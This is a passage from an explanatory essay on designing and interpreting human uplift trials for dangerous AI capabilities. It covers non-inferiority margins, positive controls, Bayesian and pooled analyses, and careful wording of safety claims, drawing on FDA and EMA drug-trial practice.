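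A relative margin therefore seems better for a trial that stands in for a much harder task, and an absolute margin for a trial close to the real task. In either case, researchers should calculate what the margin means at the success rate they expect in the control group. They should also decide before the trial what they will conclude if the control group does much better or worse than expected.

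### Who should choose the margin

How much uplift is acceptable depends on a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and how often. Suppose ten groups a year attempt one kind of attack, and a government would accept at most one extra success per century because of a new AI model. The AI model could then add no more than 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success. A trial would need about 814,000 people per arm to rule out a rise that small at a 5% success rate.

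But the trial task is only part of an attack. Suppose that one in 50 of those who pass it could complete the rest, and that AI doesn't help with the rest. A gain of 0.1 percentage points in real attacks would then correspond to a gain of five points on the task, and 326 people per group would be enough. If one in five could complete the rest, the corresponding gain on the task would be half a point, and the trial would need about 32,500 people per group. The required size therefore depends heavily on how success on the task relates to success in a real attack, which nobody has measured.

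Drug regulators have better evidence for setting their margins. When the FDA assessed the heart attack drug reteplase, past trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of that lower figure, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. Researchers running uplift trials have no comparable record of how many extra attacks follow from a given score.

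The European Medicines Agency rejects choosing a margin to fit the number of participants a company can afford, which AI developers may also be tempted to do. If a feasible trial can't rule out a meaningful difference, the agency wants researchers to acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the claim. It also doesn't let companies justify a wider margin with benefits they expect a drug to have elsewhere. AI developers could follow the same rule by deciding how much uplift would be dangerous before weighing it against a model's benefits.

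A developer has a commercial interest in a wide margin, so someone else should choose or at least approve it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that sensitive studies should have advisory boards, which could draw on national security advisers for studies of bioterrorism. The same expert suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its task represents the real threat and what different results would imply. A board could use those answers to set the margin and publish its reasoning, with any hazardous details removed. The margin would still rest on judgement, but it would be harder to adjust once the results were in.

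### Why careless trials pass

Careless mistakes usually make an effect harder to detect. Researchers trying to show uplift therefore have a reason to be careful, but in a non-inferiority test the same mistakes can produce the result a developer hopes for.

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 13%, a gain of eight points, and the margin for meaningful uplift is five points. If only 60% of the treatment group uses the AI and 20% of the control group uses it secretly, the measured gain shrinks to (0.6 − 0.2) × 8 = 3.2 points. With 2,000 people per group, the trial would wrongly support a claim of no meaningful uplift about two-thirds of the time. With 5,000 per group, it would do so about 95% of the time, because a larger trial estimates the diluted 3.2-point gain more precisely.

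*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), internationally agreed advice that the FDA adopted, lists faults that can hide a drug's effect. Most have a counterpart in uplift trials:

| Fault in a drug trial | Counterpart in an uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | Participants barely use the AI |
| Patients take other medicines that help | Control participants use other AI tools |
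| Patients recover anyway | Most people pass without AI |
| The patients are people the drug rarely helps | Participants lack the skill to act on good advice |
| Doctors misclassify the outcome | Examiners fail work that should pass |

If examiners wrongly fail 30% of successful attempts in both groups, for instance, a true gain of ten points will look like seven.

Random scoring errors don't help a model pass, because they widen the confidence interval and make it harder to get the upper limit below the margin. The FDA points out that researchers therefore still have a strong reason to measure precisely. They have much less reason to make sure that the treatment group uses the AI and the control group doesn't.

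The extreme case is a task that nobody can do. If all 68 people in each group fail, Newcombe's method puts the upper limit on the rise in success rate at 3.8 percentage points, using a one-sided 5% test. The trial would therefore rule out a five-point rise, even though the task may have been impossible with any amount of help.

To support a claim of no meaningful uplift, researchers should keep everyone in the main, intention-to-treat analysis, repeat it with the correction for actual AI use described earlier, and require the upper confidence limits from both analyses to fall below the margin. The FDA warns that intention-to-treat analysis can lead to an incorrect finding of non-inferiority, so it isn't enough on its own. Excluding everyone who broke the rules is no better, and the European Medicines Agency advises against doing so by default.

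### Showing that the trial could have found uplift

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but if researchers find none, either the treatment had no effect or the trial couldn't detect the effect it had. The FDA says that a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a side effect should ordinarily include a positive control, which is another treatment that does cause it.

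Tests of whether drugs disturb the heart's rhythm work this way. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to contract and reset, and a longer interval can trigger a dangerous rhythm. In *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the FDA sets the level of concern at an increase of about five milliseconds. To conclude that a drug doesn't need closer heart monitoring in later trials, researchers generally need the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the increase to be below ten milliseconds. They also give some participants a drug known to lengthen the QT interval, to check that the study detects the effect.

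The positive control shouldn't be too strong. If it lengthens the interval by far more than five milliseconds, detecting its effect may not show that the study could have detected a five-millisecond increase. Its effect should also be close to its usual size, since a weaker effect suggests that something in the study is shrinking the measured differences.

An uplift trial could add a group that gets help from an expert coach on the harmless stand-in task. If the coached participants do no better than people with only the internet, the task or the marking is unsuitable, and a null result for the AI is little evidence that it gives no uplift. If intensive coaching raises success from 5% to 60%, the task is possible, but the trial might still miss a ten-point gain. An hour of coaching might have an effect closer to the smallest gain the trial is meant to rule out.

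A positive control with a modest effect requires much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% with 90% power takes about 150 people per group, compared with 81 to rule out a ten-point rise when AI has no effect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 30% takes only about 36. Researchers with a limited budget could use the stronger control and check that its effect is as large as it was in a pilot. A much smaller effect would suggest that the trial also dilutes the effect of AI.

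Coaching can't show whether participants are able to use AI, because the coached group doesn't need it. Giving a group a more capable model, or one that has already produced uplift on the same task, would test this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found a gain of about 23 points on virology troubleshooting questions. Another team could repeat those questions with the same models, if they are still available, before relying on its own null result for a new model. A more capable model with no proven effect is a poor positive control, because if neither model helps, researchers can't tell whether the models provide no uplift or the trial failed to detect it.

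The FDA allows heart rhythm studies to omit the positive control if they include data at exposures well above the highest that patients are likely to reach, commonly twice as high. A developer could similarly give participants much more help than the released model would, by removing its safeguards, supplying expert-written prompts and allowing extra time. If participants do no better even with all of that, the released model probably won't help them either. But this works only if the task leaves room for improvement, so the developer would still need a pilot in which some people without AI pass and others fail.

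Researchers should also check the logs to see whether people used the AI for the parts of the task where it could help. A trial that meets the non-inferiority margin without any of this evidence can still support a weaker claim. When a drug trial has no positive control and there are no reassuring laboratory tests, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect, but it accepts that an upper limit below 10 milliseconds makes a true average effect of 20 milliseconds unlikely. AI developers could likewise claim that an effect well above the margin is unlikely.

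### Other ways to put a limit on uplift

**Bayesian analysis** gives the probability that uplift exceeds the margin, which is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know. It combines the data with a prior, a statement of what researchers believed beforehand, so the answer depends on both. Active Site's trial found a difference of −1.4 points between the groups. Approximating the uncertainty with a bell curve gives these probabilities that the true gain was more than five points:

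| Prior belief about the gain | Probability of more than 5 points |
|---|---|
| No preference for any value | 5% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 5 | 3% |
| Centred on 15, standard deviation 10 | 11% |

The last prior is centred on the 15-point gain that forecasters expected. A developer that picked the most convenient prior could report less than a third of the risk that a worried critic would calculate from the same results. Researchers should fix several priors in advance, including a pessimistic one, and report the answer for each. A Bayesian model also can't correct for participants who ignored the AI unless researchers include non-use in the model.

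In **sequential trials**, researchers analyse the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. This could save a lot of money and reveal a dangerous model sooner, but each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, a conventional 5% significance test has about a 14% chance of one. Researchers can bring the total back to 5% by using stricter thresholds at each look, provided they fix the schedule beforehand. It makes sense to stop early for strong evidence of danger but to require the full sample before concluding that there is no danger.

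The European Medicines Agency warns that changing the planned sample size partway through a trial can also substantially increase the error rate of a non-inferiority test, even when researchers don't know which group is which. If the model changes during a sequential trial, early participants' results provide little evidence about the version that later participants use.

**Partial-progress scores** can reduce the number of people a trial needs. Ruling out a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in such a score takes about 190 people per group. If skill follows a bell curve and 5% of people pass, the same gain would raise the pass rate to about 9%, and ruling out that rise with a pass-or-fail outcome would take about 530 people per group. The European Medicines Agency advises against turning a continuous measure into a pass or fail when the aim is to show that two treatments are similar.

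The margin is hard to justify because nobody knows how many extra attacks would follow from a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. An average score can hide help with the one step that stops most people, so researchers should also test the hardest steps separately.

**Pooled trials** could reach sample sizes that no single team can afford. Five trials with 65 people per group have roughly the precision of one with 325 per group, if they use the same task and similar models. Paskov and colleagues report that experts want shared libraries of tasks, which would make pooling easier. The FDA asks researchers who pool heart-rhythm data to plan the pooling in advance and check whether the studies differ, because combining studies that weren't designed for the purpose can produce bias.

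An average can also hide a dangerous result. If AI adds nothing on four tasks and 15 points on a fifth, the average gain is three points, which is below a five-point margin. A pooled estimate from published studies will be too low if alarming studies are more likely to stay private. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers didn't expect to publish three, for commercial or security reasons.

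**Tests of the model alone** can set a lower limit on danger, because anyone who can start an agent can get it to do whatever it does without direction. They can't set a firm upper limit, because a person may supply a step the model can't do or combine answers from several models. The model's failure on its own is therefore only supporting evidence for a claim of no meaningful uplift. Similarly, when drugs are tested for effects on heart rhythm, reassuring laboratory results can sometimes replace a positive control, but researchers still measure the drug's effect in people.

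### When the average hides the most capable users

Even a perfectly run non-inferiority trial can miss a large uplift confined to a few users. If AI raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points for 2% of users and does nothing for everyone else, the average gain is one point. A trial with 326 people per group and a five-point margin would then have about a 72% chance of finding no meaningful uplift. That finding would be correct about the average but badly misleading if most real attackers came from that 2%.

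Paskov and colleagues also point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, but researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals whose motives and limits are different.

It helps a little to compare how many people in each group came close to full success, as well as comparing average scores. Heart-rhythm researchers do something similar when they count how many people exceed high cut-offs, such as 500 milliseconds. But with 326 people in the treatment group, only six or seven would belong to the 2%, too few to measure the effect on them.

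It would be better to recruit people who resemble capable attackers, such as trained biologists who already use AI well. To make a claim about them, researchers need the upper confidence limit on uplift in that group alone to be below the margin. They don't need to show that AI affects experts and beginners differently, which would take far more people. A small trial can exclude a very large effect. If 20% of skilled people succeed without AI, about 31 per group are enough to exclude a 30-point rise. Excluding a rise that large wouldn't justify a claim of no meaningful uplift, but it would address the fear that AI transforms what experts can do.

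### More than one pathway

A trial of one pathway can't rule out meaningful uplift on the others, so a broader claim needs a test of each pathway it covers. These tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons like the one OpenAI used in its GPT-4 study, as long as the claim requires *every* pathway to pass. If any pathway has uplift at or above the margin, a test at the 5% level will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%.

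Requiring a model to pass on every pathway makes a harmless model more likely to fail. If each of five independent tests has 90% power, a harmless model will pass all five only 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 515 people per group for each pathway, rather than 326. A developer that tested five pathways and announced only the ones that passed would lose the requirement's protection against wrongly clearing a harmful model.

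Testing more pathways cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. A claim of no meaningful uplift also applies only to the model version tested, at the time it was tested. An expert running a hacking study told Paskov and colleagues that the same public model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a model changed this way during a trial, the results could understate the risk of the version participants started with. Paskov and colleagues consider changing model versions the only one of their nine problems that is truly specific to language models, and suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

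Even if the model itself doesn't change, users become more skilled and other tools improve. A safety claim should therefore have an expiry date, and should expire sooner if the developer weakens the safeguards, gives the model new tools or learns of a better way to use it.

### What the existing advice leaves out

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about these problems in July and August 2025. Their main conclusion was that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe, so decisions should rest on several studies with different designs. They also suggested combining trials with forecasting and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than researchers can answer it.

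The study included interviews with 16 of the 53 people contacted. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the study reveals little about how companies weigh a weak result against a release date. It also collects proposed remedies without testing whether they work.

*Principles and Guidelines* turns established practice from medicine, psychology and economics into 33 recommendations. One that would prevent a lot of confusion is that every study's abstract should state whether the researchers designed it to find a difference, to test non-inferiority or equivalence, or only to explore. Another is that researchers should set rules in advance for when problems with the data, such as a sudden rise in dropout or too little use of the AI, should pause or stop a trial.

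The 33 guidelines offer little advice on showing that an effect is absent. They tell researchers to "consider" equivalence testing if they expect little or no effect, and to set a threshold for practical importance, but they don't explain how to derive that threshold for a dangerous capability. None of them calls for a positive control. That is understandable in general guidance, since most trials of AI look for benefits, but a standard for safety claims should require both a justified threshold and evidence that the trial could have detected uplift. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

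### Wording the claim

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a useful template for reporting a result. It names the people and the task, the AI they could use, the size of the effect with its interval, the alternative and the period, and then adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. "No meaningful uplift" leaves out all of this. The table shows what a developer could reasonably say instead, using invented results and a five-point margin:

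| Design | Wording it would justify |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model alone | "The model did not complete these tasks by itself under the conditions we tried." |
| Trial designed to find uplift, with a non-significant result | "We did not establish whether the model helps. A gain of up to 12 points is compatible with our data." |
| Bayesian analysis with several priors | "Depending on the starting assumptions, we estimate a 3% to 11% chance that the gain exceeds five points." |
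| Pooled trials | "The average gain across these tasks was below five points. The gain on a particular task may have been larger." |
| Non-inferiority test without a positive control | "The measured gain was below five points, but we have not shown that the trial could have detected a larger one." |
| Non-inferiority test with a positive control and verified use | "Beginners with this version of the model gained less than five points on this task, compared with the internet alone." |
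| Separate tests of that kind on several pathways, with beginners and experts | "The gain was below five points on each of the five pathways we tested, for both groups. This claim expires in six months." |

Researchers can word a claim from a sequential trial the same way as one from a fixed-size trial if the thresholds account for repeated looks at the data. When the outcome is a partial-progress score, the claim needs to describe the score, such as "less than 0.3 standard deviations", unless researchers have shown how the score relates to complete success.

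The strength of a claim should also depend on who can check it. *Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes between disclosing what researchers did, sharing the data and materials, having someone independent verify them, and repeating the work. For hazardous tasks, a developer may have good reasons not to publish everything, but it could still let a government institute or outside auditor confirm that it fixed the margin before the trial, included every participant and reported every pathway it tested.
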